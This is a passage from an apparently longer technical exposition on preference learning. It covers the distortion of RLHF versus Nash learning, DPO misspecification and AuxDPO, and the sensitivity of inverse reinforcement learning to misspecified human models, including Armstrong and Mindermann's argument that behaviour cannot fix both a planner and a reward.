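Ordinary reward-model training does worse. When the policy is unconstrained, the distortion from this training can be close to β for large β, and it never exceeds the optimal distortion squared, or about 5.5 when β = 4.6. But in practice developers keep the trained model close to the one they started from, usually with a penalty on the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two. Under such a limit, the distortion can grow exponentially with β. A version of Gölz and colleagues' example, again with β = 4.6, shows why.

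| Response | Utility to 5% of people | Utility to 95% of people | Mean utility | Preferred to R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 5.1% |
| Q | 1 | 0 | 0.05 | 5.9% |
| R | 0 | 1 | 0.95 | |

Suppose R appears in about a hundred times as many comparisons as P or Q. The rewards for P and Q then depend almost entirely on how they do against R, and Q does slightly better because a minority of people like it very much. This would be harmless if the policy could produce R. But if the starting model almost never produces R and the policy has to stay close to that model, it can only choose between P and Q. It picks Q, which has about a quarter of P's mean utility. People asked to compare P and Q directly prefer P about 70% of the time, but the dataset contains hardly any such comparisons.

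The distortion gets worse if the two responses in a comparison are not drawn independently. For any β, Gölz and colleagues construct cases in which the distortion of reward-model training has no upper limit. They point out that Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks language models by users' comparisons, fits the same preference model and deliberately shows new and highly ranked language models more often. The top-ranked model might not be the most useful on average, although they don't show that this has happened.

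These are worst cases, and a method with a better worst case can do worse on a particular problem. A majority of the canteen's customers prefer A to each of the other dishes, so Nash learning serves A however the questions are distributed. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to data in which all pairs are equally common serves B, which is better. Gölz and colleagues' measure also assumes that one person's utility of 1 is worth as much as another's. Drawing the comparisons from the starting model itself would rule out the mismatch in the P, Q and R example, but they leave open how well reward-model training does in that case.

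Later papers extend this idea. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) notes that Nash learning keeps its optimal guarantee when a penalty replaces the strict limit, if the comparison is with policies that move no further from the starting model. *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice* (2025) studies utilities that are linear in known features of the responses, which makes the measure robust to adding duplicate responses. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) seeks guarantees for groups of people, and cites a follow-up by Oko, Ulichney, Haghtalab and Bao whose title calls reinforcement learning from human feedback "a decent utilitarian aligner". Haghtalab also co-wrote the original paper, so the exponential lower bound probably does not settle how well ordinary training can do.

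### Guarantees when the model is true

The picture is much brighter if everyone shares one reward function and answers as Bradley-Terry predicts. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, assume in addition that the reward is a weighted sum of d known features. With n comparisons, the error in the estimated weights is then at most a constant times

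√[(d + ln(1/δ)) / (γ²n)]

with probability at least 1 − δ, apart from a small regularisation term. The error is measured only in directions that the comparisons cover. If no two flats in the data differ in whether they have a balcony, the bound says nothing about the value of a balcony.

A policy that maximises the fitted reward can therefore fail. Zhu and colleagues give an example with four actions in which its expected loss is at least 0.1 however many comparisons the learner has. They recommend a pessimistic learner, which considers all the weights consistent with the data and picks the policy with the highest worst-case reward across them. If the data cover the features of the best policy well, the pessimistic learner's loss shrinks in proportion to √(d/n), and no method can improve on that rate by more than a constant factor.

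Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, show how to turn any reinforcement learning algorithm that needs numerical rewards into one that learns from comparisons, which it chooses as it goes. An interface between the algorithm and the person keeps a set of reward functions that are consistent with the answers so far. When the algorithm needs the reward for a course of action, the interface checks whether all the functions in the set give roughly the same value. If they do, it returns that value without asking anyone. If they don't, it repeatedly asks a person to compare the course of action with a fixed reference, works out the reward from how often the person gives each answer, and discards the functions that don't fit.

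The algorithm needs no more interaction with its environment than it would with true rewards. The number of questions is at most about

d² / (α² · g(ε)²),

up to logarithmic factors. Here d measures how hard the class of reward functions is to learn. The robustness term g(ε) is the largest error in the rewards that the algorithm can tolerate while still finding a policy within ε of the best. For problems with a limited number of states and H steps, g(ε) is typically proportional to ε/H, so halving ε takes four times as many questions.

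The constants γ and α both describe how steep the logistic curve is at its flattest point within the range of possible reward differences. The factor 1/α² is about 26 if rewards can differ by at most 1, about 490 if they can differ by 3, and almost half a billion if they can differ by 10. It grows because when people nearly always give the same answer, their answers reveal little about how strong the preference is. So even a correct model can need an impractical number of answers.

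Wang and colleagues' guarantee assumes that the true reward belongs to the class and that the learner knows the exact curve linking reward differences to answers. If the first assumption fails, all the functions in the set may agree on a wrong number, and the interface will not send the query that would expose the error. The robustness term does not fix this because it only covers errors that are small everywhere. If the second assumption fails, Wang and colleagues prove that the best policy can be impossible to determine even with only two candidate curves.

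For instance, suppose someone prefers A to B 80% of the time, B to C 70% of the time and A to C 90.3% of the time. With the logistic curve, A's advantage over B is 1.64 times B's advantage over C. With another smooth curve through the same three percentages, it could be 1.5 times. A gamble with a 39% chance of A and a 61% chance of C is better than getting B for certain if the ratio is above 1.56, so the gamble is better under the logistic curve and B is better under the other.

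When no reward function fits people's preferences, Wang and colleagues look for a policy that is preferred to each alternative at least half the time. Nash learning has the same aim.

### When the policy limits the reward

Direct preference optimisation can go wrong even when all the answers follow Bradley-Terry. This method skips the separate reward model and reads a reward off the language model itself, so that the implied reward for a response is

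λ · ln(probability under the trained model / probability under the starting model),

where λ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. Training adjusts the language model until these implied rewards fit the comparisons. The justification for the method assumes that the language model can represent every possible distribution of responses. A real network can't, because it has far fewer parameters than there are combinations of prompts and responses.

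The decision class therefore also serves as the class of reward functions. Limiting it can make the true reward unreachable, whereas in Bhatia and colleagues' setting a limited decision class does not impair what the learner finds out about utilities. Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) prove in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* that, when the true reward is unreachable, direct preference optimisation finds the implied reward closest to it in Kullback-Leibler divergence, weighted by how often each pair appears in the data. The same sum determines which dish the canteen serves.

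The paper's example has three responses, here called Good, Best and Poor, with rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The model starts by giving each a probability of one third, and it has only one adjustable parameter, θ. The three probabilities are always in the ratio e^θ : e^(−θ) : 1, so making Good more likely makes Best less likely. The table gives the results of training on unlimited answers about a single pair of responses, with λ = 1.

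| Response | True reward | Before training | Only Good and Poor compared | Only Good and Best compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 2 | 33% | 67% | 19% |
| Best | 3 | 33% | 9% | 51% |
| Poor | 1 | 33% | 24% | 31% |
| Mean reward | | 2.00 | 1.85 | 2.20 |

People prefer Good to Poor 73% of the time, and the model can match this only by setting θ to 1, which nearly eliminates Best. Its mean reward ends up lower than before training. Gopalan and colleagues show that the same thing happens when all three pairs appear in the data but comparisons of Good and Poor greatly outnumber the rest, if the penalty is strong enough. If a developer first learned the rewards accurately and then trained the same limited model to maximise them, the mean reward could not fall.

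Gopalan and colleagues propose a fix called AuxDPO, which adds an adjustable number to the implied reward of each response in the training data. These numbers let the fit match the true rewards even when the language model can't. A penalty restricts them to adjustments that, to a first approximation, don't change which policy is best, so they can absorb the misfit without distorting what the model learns. With a strong enough penalty λ, AuxDPO provably comes arbitrarily close to the policy that two-stage training would find with the true rewards. The proof covers only models that stay near their starting point.

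AuxDPO was tested on three small language models. Before training, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model correctly answered 25.4% of the questions in MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic knowledge. After training on general preference data, it scored 27.1% with direct preference optimisation and 39.3% with AuxDPO. When the training data came from the test's own subject matter, the scores were 46.6% and 52.0%. AuxDPO also beat two other direct methods in every comparison except on one test of a 1-billion-parameter model.

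The gains are large, but it is less clear that they come from removing the misspecification. The extra numbers make the training more flexible whether or not they remove it, and the main comparisons don't include the two-stage training that AuxDPO is supposed to match. Accuracy on exam questions is also an indirect measure of whether a model has learned what people prefer. AuxDPO only corrects for the limits of the language model. If the people who gave the preferences disagree like the canteen's customers, AuxDPO still fits a Bradley-Terry model, and the result still depends on which pairs they saw.

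## How far off is a reward inferred from behaviour when the human model is slightly wrong?

A learner that watches people instead of questioning them also needs a human model, which will also be partly false. In inverse reinforcement learning, the human model is a function f that maps each reward function to the policy that someone with that reward would follow. The learner observes a policy π and infers a reward function R with f(R) = π. If the person actually acts by a different rule g, and her true reward is R\*, the learner sees g(R\*) and chooses some R for which f(R) = g(R\*). This R may differ from R\* even if the learner has enough data to know her policy exactly.

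### Several rewards for one policy

Some of this difference would remain even if the human model were perfect. Suppose a woman decides each evening whether to go for a run. Staying in has a reward of 0, while running has a reward a for the run itself and a reward b, one step later, for how she feels. Her discount factor γ is the weight she gives to a reward one step away compared with an immediate one, so running is worth a + γb to her. She is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1 and γ = 0.7, and she runs on 38% of evenings. An observer who knows both β and γ can infer that a + 0.7b = −0.5, but he can't determine a and b separately.

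| Possible runner | a | b | Value of running at γ = 0.7 | Value at γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dislikes running, feels good afterwards | −4 | 5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Slightly dislikes running, feels nothing afterwards | −0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Likes running, feels awful afterwards | 3 | −5 | −0.5 | −1.5 |

The three reward functions differ by potential shaping, which gives each state s a number Φ(s) and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Setting Φ to 5 for the state after the run and to 0 elsewhere turns the first row's reward function into the second's. With γ = 0.7, the runner then receives 3.5 more at the start and 5 less one step later, and these cancel because the later 5 is discounted to 3.5.

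Two other changes also preserve the order of policies. One multiplies all rewards by the same positive number. The other, called S′-redistribution, moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the action's expected reward. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) proves that two reward functions rank all policies in the same order exactly when some combination of these three changes turns one into the other.

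At γ = 0.7 all three runners should stay in, so it doesn't matter which one the observer has in mind. At γ = 0.9 the first should run and the other two shouldn't. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, find the same pattern in general. For the usual human models, partial identifiability does no harm if the learner uses the reward in the environment where it watched the person, but the reward isn't guaranteed to be right in a new environment.

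### A definition of robustness

To say when a false model is good enough, Skalse and Abate first choose which reward functions to treat as equivalent. They use two versions. Under the weaker one, reward functions are equivalent if they have the same optimal policies. Under the stronger one, they must rank all policies in the same order. A human model f is then robust to misspecification with g if four conditions hold:

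1. Whenever f(R₁) = g(R₂), R₁ and R₂ are equivalent.
2. Whenever f(R₁) = f(R₂), R₁ and R₂ are equivalent.
3. Every policy that g can produce is one that f can produce.
4. f and g are not the same function.

The first condition is the most important. It requires that if a person with reward R₂ acts by the rule g, any reward R₁ the learner infers from her behaviour is as good as R₂.

The second condition requires the learner to succeed when its model is correct. Without it, f could pass even if it predicted the same behaviour for two people with very different rewards, as long as people who act by g never behave that way. The third condition ensures that the learner never sees behaviour that its model rules out. A learner that expects deterministic choices, for example, may be unable to infer a reward for someone who chooses by tossing a coin. The fourth requires only that f and g differ, so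 that there is some misspecification to be robust to.

The kind of equivalence a learner needs depends on its decision class. A learner that can carry out the optimal policy only has to identify it. Otherwise, it has to choose between imperfect policies, so it needs a correct ranking of them, just as the car with two flawed rules needed its mistakes ranked by severity. AIhub makes a similar point about complex environments, where a learner often can't compute an optimal policy.

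### How the standard models do

The model that assumes optimal behaviour is not robust to any misspecification. It treats every choice as optimal, so if someone regularly makes a mistake, the learner infers that she wanted the result. Even if she is perfectly rational, the learner can't recover her full ranking of policies, because her choices only show what she likes best.

Boltzmann rationality does much better on the weaker test. The learner still finds the right optimal policies if the person has some chance of taking every action and is most likely to take the best ones. For example, she might pick the best action 60% of the time in every state, however much worse the other actions are, and otherwise choose at random. Skalse and Abate show that these two requirements are necessary as well as sufficient.

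On the stronger test, Boltzmann rationality is robust only to a wrong β. If the learner assumes β = 1 when the true value is 2, it infers rewards twice as large as the real ones, which doesn't change any ranking. This holds only if β is the same in every state, which it wasn't in the earlier example of people judging stop signs from dark photographs. The learner also fails this test with the woman who is right 60% of the time, because it infers that all her mistakes are equally bad.

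The maximum causal entropy model assumes that a person maximises

E[Σ γᵗ · (R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) + α·H(π(sₜ)))],

where H is the entropy of her choice, a measure of how evenly she spreads it over the available actions, and α is a weight. She therefore gets a bonus for going where she has many acceptable options. Skalse and Abate defend this as a rough description of people who know they make mistakes. Such a person may prefer a direct train to a slightly faster route with connections that she could miss.

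On the stronger test, the maximum causal entropy model is robust only to a wrong α, so a learner that confuses it with Boltzmann rationality can make bad choices. Suppose the street to the left has one restaurant, worth 2 to a visitor, and the street to the right has ten, each worth 1. Ignoring discounting, a visitor who follows the maximum causal entropy model with α = 1 values the right-hand street at 1 + ln 10 = 3.3, so she turns right 79% of the time. A learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality with β = 1 treats her as comparing only the best restaurant on each side. It infers that each restaurant on the right is worth 3.3 and sends her to one of them, although she would prefer the one on the left.

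On both tests, none of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor or to wrong transition probabilities (the chances that an action leads to each possible next state). But the tests require an exact match, and Skalse and Abate acknowledge that the inferred reward would presumably be similar to the true one if the assumed discount factor were nearly right. Checking this requires a way to measure how similar two reward functions are.

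### The STARC distance

The obvious measure is the Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of squared differences between the rewards. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, reject it because it can be huge for reward functions that rank all policies the same way and tiny for ones that rank them in opposite ways. They use a STARC metric instead, which removes irrelevant differences before it compares two reward functions:

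1. Among all the reward functions that differ from R by potential shaping and S′-redistribution, take the one with the smallest Euclidean length.
2. Divide it by its length, so that scale no longer matters. (If the length is zero, leave it as it is.)
3. Take half the Euclidean distance between the two results.

The calculation is easy when someone makes only one decision. Suppose three options have rewards of 3, 2 and 1. Potential shaping can then only add the same number to every reward, so the first step subtracts the mean, giving (1, 0, −1). The second step divides this by √2.

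| Inferred rewards | Euclidean distance from (3, 2, 1) | STARC distance |
|---|---|---|
| (103, 102, 101) | 173.2 | 0 |
| (30, 20, 10) | 33.7 | 0 |
| (3, 2, 2) | 1.0 | 0.26 |
| (2, 3, 1) | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| (1, 2, 3) | 2.8 | 1 |

The STARC distance between two reward functions is 0 when they rank policies in the same order and 1 when they rank them in opposite orders. It also bounds the worst-case regret from above and below, up to constant factors. Skalse and Abate describe two reward functions at a distance of 0.5 as nearly orthogonal, but by their formula a right angle gives 0.71 and 0.5 corresponds to 60 degrees. An error of 0.5 is still serious, since in the table it results from swapping the best option with the second best.

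With this distance, the definition of robustness changes only in that R₁ and R₂ must be at most ε apart rather than equivalent, and f is then called ε-robust to misspecification with g. Skalse and Abate prove that a Boltzmann or maximum causal entropy model is ε-robust if and only if each person behaves exactly as the model predicts for someone whose reward function is within ε of hers. This condition is hard to apply because one would have to translate a bias into a change of reward before knowing whether the bias does any harm. Their other theorems therefore cover particular kinds of error.

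### A wrong discount factor

Suppose the observer believes the runner's discount factor is 0.9 when it is actually 0.7. Her true rewards are a = −4 and b = 5, and he already knows a, the reward for the run itself. From the 38% of evenings on which she runs, he infers that −4 + 0.9b = −0.5, which makes b about 3.89 instead of 5. A fitness app that uses his estimate and plans with γ = 0.9 would calculate the value of running as −0.5 and recommend that she stay in. With her true rewards, running is worth 0.5 at that discount factor.

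Whether this is bad advice depends on why she discounts so heavily. If she sees her impatience as a weakness and would rather plan with γ = 0.9, the advice repeats her mistake. If 0.7 reflects how much she really cares about tomorrow, staying in is the right advice, but only because the app's two errors cancel out.

In this example, the error shrinks as the assumed discount factor approaches the true one. If she discounts at 0.89 and he assumes 0.9, he infers a b of 4.94. But this relies on his knowing a. Skalse and Abate prove that without such knowledge, even the smallest error in the discount factor removes the guarantee. Their theorem covers any human model that potential shaping doesn't affect, including all three standard ones, and any environment in which actions make a difference. If the assumed and true discount factors differ at all, the model is not ε-robust for any ε below 0.5,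 whichever discount factor one uses to compare the rewards.

Two more runners, who both discount at 0.89, show why.

| Runner | a | b | Value of running at γ = 0.89 | Value at γ = 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | −89 | 100 | 0 | 1 |
| Second | 89 | −100 | 0 | −1 |

Both are indifferent, so each runs on half of all evenings. The learner sees identical behaviour, so it must infer the same reward for both. At γ = 0.9, however, their true rewards rank the policies in opposite orders and are a STARC distance of 1 apart, so any reward the learner infers is at least 0.5 away from one of them.

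The same argument applies to a learner that knows the runners' discount factor is 0.89 but has to evaluate their rewards with a discount factor of 0.9. The theorem is therefore largely a result about partial identifiability. A person's behaviour under one discount factor does not determine what would be best for her under another, however close the two are.

For the runners, the downside and the benefit both have to be about a hundred times as large as the difference between them, or about a thousand times if the discount factors were 0.899 and 0.9. Few people feel this strongly about jogging, but over long delays, a small error in the discount factor matters even for ordinary rewards. Suppose an investment costs 1 now and returns 4 after a hundred steps. At γ = 0.99, the return has a present value of 1.46, so the investment is worth making. At γ = 0.98, the present value is only 0.53, so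 it isn't. Published estimates of how people discount the future cover a fairly wide range, so an error of 0.01 would be easy to make.

### Wrong dynamics and small slips

A similar theorem holds for transition probabilities. Suppose someone is walking on an icy grid. When she tries to step right, she is equally likely to end up directly to the right, up and to the right, or down and to the right, and she slips in the same way in the other directions. One possible reward function gives her 1 point for each of the three moves to the right. Another takes away 1 point for the straight move and gives her 2 for each diagonal one. Both give her an average of 1 point for trying to step right, since (−1 + 2 + 2)/3 = 1, and both reverse the signs for moves to the left, so she behaves the same way under either. A learner that assumes there is no ice would conclude from the first reward function that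 she wants to go right and from the second that she wants to go left.

This example is adapted from Skalse and Abate, who prove that the problem arises whenever the assumed probabilities are wrong, even for a single action in a single state. As with discounting, a smaller error requires larger rewards that almost cancel for the problem to arise.

Their third result covers people who deviate slightly from the human model in some unspecified way. For the Boltzmann and maximum causal entropy models, and for any other model in which behaviour changes continuously with reward, a small enough deviation does not guarantee a small error in the inferred reward, for any ε below 1. If someone values option A 0.02 more than option B and is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1, she picks A 50.5% of the time. With the opposite preference, she would pick A 49.5% of the time. A human model that is wrong by one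 percentage point can therefore reverse the preference inferred from her choices.

Skalse and Abate admit that this isn't very worrying on its own, since it concerns someone who hardly cares what happens. But they show that excluding reward functions below some minimum size doesn't help, because potential shaping can make any reward function large without changing anyone's behaviour.

A different restriction would work for the Boltzmann model, at least in theory. It would set lower and upper limits on the size of the reward function, measured after the first step of the STARC calculation has removed everything that doesn't affect behaviour. The lower limit would exclude people who are almost indifferent, and the upper limit would exclude people who almost never err and so reveal little about how strongly they feel. A standard continuity argument shows that, between these limits, small enough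 deviations cause only small errors, but it doesn't establish how small the deviations have to be.

### A bound on the error

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reach a more hopeful conclusion. Their learner fits the reward's parameters θ by maximum likelihood. They measure the error in the reward as ‖θ̃ − θ\*‖², the squared Euclidean distance between the learner's parameters and the true ones. They measure the error in the human model as the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the person's actual behaviour and the behaviour the model predicts for the same reward. They assume that only one θ fits the data best, which rules out partial identifiability.

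A small error in the human model can cause a large error in the inferred reward. For any problem with continuous actions, any assumed human model and any dataset, there is a person whose behaviour is as close to the model as one likes, in every state and for every reward, but for whom the squared error in the inferred reward is more than half of the largest possible.

In their illustration, a person picks a number between 0 and 1. Low numbers are better for her when θ is near 0, and high numbers are better when it is near 1. The learner assumes Boltzmann rationality, sees her make a single choice close to 1, and infers that θ is close to 1. In fact θ is close to 0, and people with such a low θ have a strange bias that makes them a billion times more likely than the model predicts to choose from a tiny interval around the number she chose. If the interval is 10⁻¹³ wide, she chooses from it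 only about once in 17,000 times, so the divergence between her behaviour and the model is only about 0.001.

Hong and colleagues doubt that anything like this would happen in practice. The bias has to affect exactly the actions in the dataset, as if someone had designed the person after seeing the data. Their proof also requires the observed actions to be the person's most likely ones, but only in the sense of having the highest probability density. An action can meet that condition even if she almost never takes it.

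The good news requires strong log-concavity. This means that as θ moves away from its best-fitting value, the fit gets worse at least as fast as a quadratic function with some curvature c > 0. Under this condition, Hong and colleagues bound the expected error by

‖θ̃ − θ\*‖² ≤ (2/c) · (average divergence between the person and the model),

where the average is over the states the person visits, and the divergence is calculated at her true reward.

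With unlimited data there is a short proof. Let D(θ) be the average divergence between her actual behaviour and the model's prediction for reward θ. Maximum likelihood picks the θ̃ that minimises D, as it did for the preference models fitted to comparisons. By strong log-concavity,

D(θ\*) ≥ D(θ̃) + (c/2) · ‖θ̃ − θ\*‖².

D(θ̃) can't be negative, so dropping it and rearranging gives the bound. The published proof is different, and its last step is faulty. That step treats an average as a Kullback-Leibler divergence, and therefore as never negative, but the actions being averaged over come from the wrong distribution. The short argument avoids this problem and needs log-concavity only for the learner's own model.

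Suppose someone chooses between two options whose rewards differ by θ\* = 1. A Boltzmann model with β = 1 predicts that she will pick the better one 73.1% of the time, but she actually does so 70% of the time. The divergence between her actual and predicted choices is 0.0024. If θ can lie anywhere between −3 and 3, then c is about 0.045, and the bound limits the error in θ to 0.33. The learner infers θ = ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85, so the actual error is 0.15.

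### When the bound applies

Roughly speaking, log-concavity means that once an action has become less attractive as a reward increases, it can't become more attractive again as the reward increases further. If someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, for instance, making chocolate better shouldn't lead her to choose vanilla. Many biases would satisfy this condition, but it can fail even when the person has no bias. In an example from Hong and colleagues, going up from the centre of a three-by-three grid is the best move when θ is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not between 4 and 6.

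For two kinds of bias, they also bound the divergence itself. If the person uses a discount factor γ\* and the learner assumes γ̃, the divergence is at most

2 · |A| · R_max · |γ̃ − γ\*| / [(1 − γ̃)(1 − γ\*)],

where |A| is the number of actions and R_max is the largest possible reward. A similar formula covers people who misjudge the transition probabilities. So the error in the reward shrinks to zero as the assumed discount factor approaches the true one, which seems to contradict Skalse and Abate.

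In practice, the bound on the divergence can be far too loose to be useful. With five actions, a largest reward of 3 and discount factors of 0.97 and 0.98, the bound is 500. A learner that assumed the person moved at random would have a divergence of at most ln 5, or about 1.6. The bound therefore shows that the error eventually vanishes, but gives little indication of its size for realistic discount factors.

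### Experiments with simulated and real people

Hong and colleagues' experiments give a better idea of how large the errors are. In the first set, a simulated person crosses one of three 8 × 4 grids, avoiding lava, to reach a goal worth 3 or a nearer waypoint worth 1. She slips on 30% of moves, going in a different direction from the one she chose. The learner is given everything except the goal's value, for which it considers 64 possibilities between 1 and 4, and it assumes that she is noisily optimal. The researchers made her either underestimate the chance of slipping or discount the future too heavily, and varied the strength of each bias. On all three grids, small divergences from the learner's model of her led to small errors in the inferred value.

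The second set used Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The learner had to infer which of 32 possible positions the pad was in from 10,000 observations. Some simulated players misjudged how strongly the engines would accelerate the craft, and others had not finished learning the game. Again, whenever the human model was nearly right, the learner inferred nearly the right position.

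Finally, ten people played a version with simpler controls. They tended not to allow properly for gravity, and often crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. Hong and colleagues trained a program to imitate these players, treated it as the true human policy, and moved the learner's human model in steps from near-optimal play to this imitation. The error in the inferred position fell as the model approached the imitation, with no sign that a small error in the model could be disastrous.

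These results are encouraging for the biases they cover, but every experiment had only one unknown number, which the learner chose from a short list that covered the true value. The runners' rewards, by contrast, were ambiguous because two numbers were unknown. The last experiment was also a fairly easy test, because its human models were all mixtures of good play and the imitation, so they approached the truth in a straight line. A designer who improves a model by guesswork may instead remove one bias while leaving or adding another.

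### Why the conclusions differ

The runner example shows how both sets of theorems can be true. If a and b are both unknown, every pair with the same a + γb predicts the same behaviour. The fit is then completely flat in one direction, so c is zero and Hong and colleagues' bound doesn't apply. The first and second runners lie at opposite ends of this flat direction. If the observer knows a, only one value of b fits, and a small error in the discount factor causes a small error in b.

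A learner can tolerate a slightly wrong human model if it knows enough about the form of the reward. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the possible reward functions could avoid some of their negative results. If the runner could get a reward only for the run itself, for example, the discount factor would not affect whether she should go. But a restriction helps only if the true reward satisfies it. A learner that fixed b at zero would find a unique answer for every runner, but that answer would be wrong for anyone who runs for the feeling afterwards.

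The two groups also measure errors differently. Hong and colleagues compare parameters because the learner may have to use the reward in an environment it has never seen, and some environments would turn even a slight disagreement into a large loss. Skalse and Abate object that parameters can be close even when the preferences they imply are completely reversed, as can happen with someone who is almost indifferent. They also object that the reward is rarely unique, and that Hong and colleagues don't establish whether log-concavity holds in typical cases. Hong and colleagues warn that anyone who relies on their bound when log-concavity fails could make catastrophic errors without noticing.

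Each choice of distance has a drawback. The STARC distance counts only differences that could affect a decision, but it gives the same weight to a weak preference as to a strong one. A single bad pair of reward functions is enough to violate Skalse and Abate's definition, so their theorems don't show how often a learner would go badly wrong with ordinary people. Skalse and Abate suggest restricting the analysis to a set of likely reward functions, so that a guarantee for that set would hold with high probability.

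The first theorems about discounting compare people who all discount exponentially, at different rates. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) extends the earlier pessimistic results to people who discount hyperbolically or in other non-exponential ways. It shows that such a person's behaviour generally doesn't contain enough information about their reward to identify the correct optimal policy.

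*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) cites both groups as evidence that inferring rewards can be very brittle when the human model is wrong, including in continuous control problems. This is a one-sided reading of Hong and colleagues, whose continuous control experiments suggested the opposite. Both groups' results are consistent with the paper's broader conclusion that methods relying on behaviour alone need strong assumptions about how rewards produce that behaviour.

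## Can the learner work out the human model as well?

The robustness theorems for inferred rewards address how wrong a human model chosen in advance can be. A learner could instead estimate the human model together with the reward. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone can't determine both.

The human model, called a planner, is a function p that takes a reward function R and returns a policy p(R). The reward function describes what the person wants, and the planner describes how well or badly she pursues it. The learner knows only the policy π and has to find a planner and a reward function for which p(R) = π. For example, if a man buys chocolate at the till every Friday, the learner has to work out from that behaviour both what he wants and how well he pursues it.

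| Planner | What he wants | What would help him |
|---|---|---|
| Always takes the best option | Chocolate | More chocolate |
| Always takes the worst option | To avoid chocolate | No chocolate |
| Buys chocolate out of habit, whatever the reward | Nothing in particular | Nothing |
| Gives in to temptation at the till | To eat less sugar | A till without chocolate |

All four pairs predict the same purchases. The first three exist for any policy. The rational pair assigns each action a reward of 1 if the person takes it and 0 if she doesn't. Reversing the signs of these rewards gives the agent that minimises its reward, and a planner that ignores the reward function gives the fixed habit. The habit planner predicts the same behaviour with every possible reward function, so behaviour rules out none of them.

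The ambiguity in the runner's rewards did no harm as long as the learner stayed in the environment where it had watched her. Here the candidates disagree about what to do even in that environment, and watching in more environments may not help. The loss can be large. For any policy the learner follows, its regret under R plus its regret under −R equals the difference in value between the best and worst policies for R, so its regret is at least half that difference under at least one of R and −R.

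### Why simplicity does not help

The usual advice is to take the simplest explanation that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner and reward function by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both. Adding one instruction, "apply the planner to the reward function", turns a program for any pair that fits into a program for the policy, so no such pair can have a program much shorter than the shortest one for the policy itself. The habit pair's program is hardly longer than that, since it only adds "ignore the reward and do this".

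Suppose the shortest program for the man's policy takes a million bits and each extra instruction takes a hundred. Then every pair takes at least 999,900 bits, and the habit pair takes at most about 1,000,100. The rational pair and the reward-minimising pair in the first two rows also take at most about 1,000,100 bits each.

Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the correct pair is much longer, because it also has to specify which parts of his behaviour are mistakes and how large those mistakes are. In an experiment they mention, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods. A correct planner would have to include the strength of this effect, which seems to differ between chocolate and wine. They also point out that people disagree about what counts as rational, and that nobody has found a simple way to infer preferences from behaviour.

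This part of the argument is plausible but unproven. If people have goals and plan for them, the shortest program for their behaviour may already contain both, and the correct planner and reward function would then be about as short as the other pairs. Even then, simplicity would not single out the correct pair, because reversing the signs in both the planner and the reward function takes only a few more bits and gives the opposite reward function with the same behaviour.

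Pairs that are "about equally" complex can still differ by several bits. If each extra bit halves a pair's prior probability, a ten-bit difference makes one pair about a thousand times as probable as the other. But the argument doesn't ensure that the difference favours the correct pair.

The result also depends on the programming language. In a contrived language, a single character could stand for the correct pair. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore assume a "reasonable" language, in which operations such as reversing a sign are short. They show that a preference for simplicity still doesn't identify the correct pair when simplicity includes a program's running time as well as its length, at least if planners can read the code of a reward function.

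### What else the learner can use

People judge each other's wishes and mistakes all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they didn't learn from watching behaviour, and call these normative assumptions.

Such assumptions can be modest, and most methods already include one. Bhatia and colleagues' learner doesn't restrict the utility function, but it assumes that people answer wrongly less than half the time. This assumption lets it distinguish the utility function u from its reversal, 1 − u. Without it, someone with utility function 1 − u who got every question wrong would give the same answers as someone with utility function u who got every question right. Boltzmann models rule out the same reversal by requiring β ≥ 0.

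Knowing something about human biases helps more. A learner can assume, for example, that a person discounts hyperbolically, and estimate the strength of the discounting along with her rewards. This works only if the learner assumes the right bias. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who allows a month for a paper that she expects to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline because she underestimated the work. A learner that assumes hyperbolic discounting might conclude that she enjoys writing late into the night.

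A third kind of evidence comes from how a person reaches a decision. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice holds a very strong hand at poker, and only one unlikely pair of cards would let Bob beat her. Bob is playing very confidently, and Alice calls his bet. She may want his money and be relying on the odds, or she may want to flatter him by losing and be taking his confidence as a sign that he has the better hand. The call fits both goals, though they are opposites. An observer who could look inside her head and see whether she was working from the cards or from Bob's manner could tell which goal explains the call. But the observer would first have to know which processes in her brain represent the cards and which represent Bob.

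### Learning biases from demonstrations

Shah and colleagues tested whether a learner could do without a fixed human model in practice. They assumed that a person plans in the same way in similar environments. To exclude the reversed explanations, they also assumed either that the learner knows the person's rewards in some of the environments or that the person is close to optimal.

The learner's planner was a value iteration network, a neural network structured like a standard planning algorithm. It takes a map and a set of rewards and outputs a policy. Gradient descent can fit the planner when the rewards are known, or fit the rewards when the planner is known.

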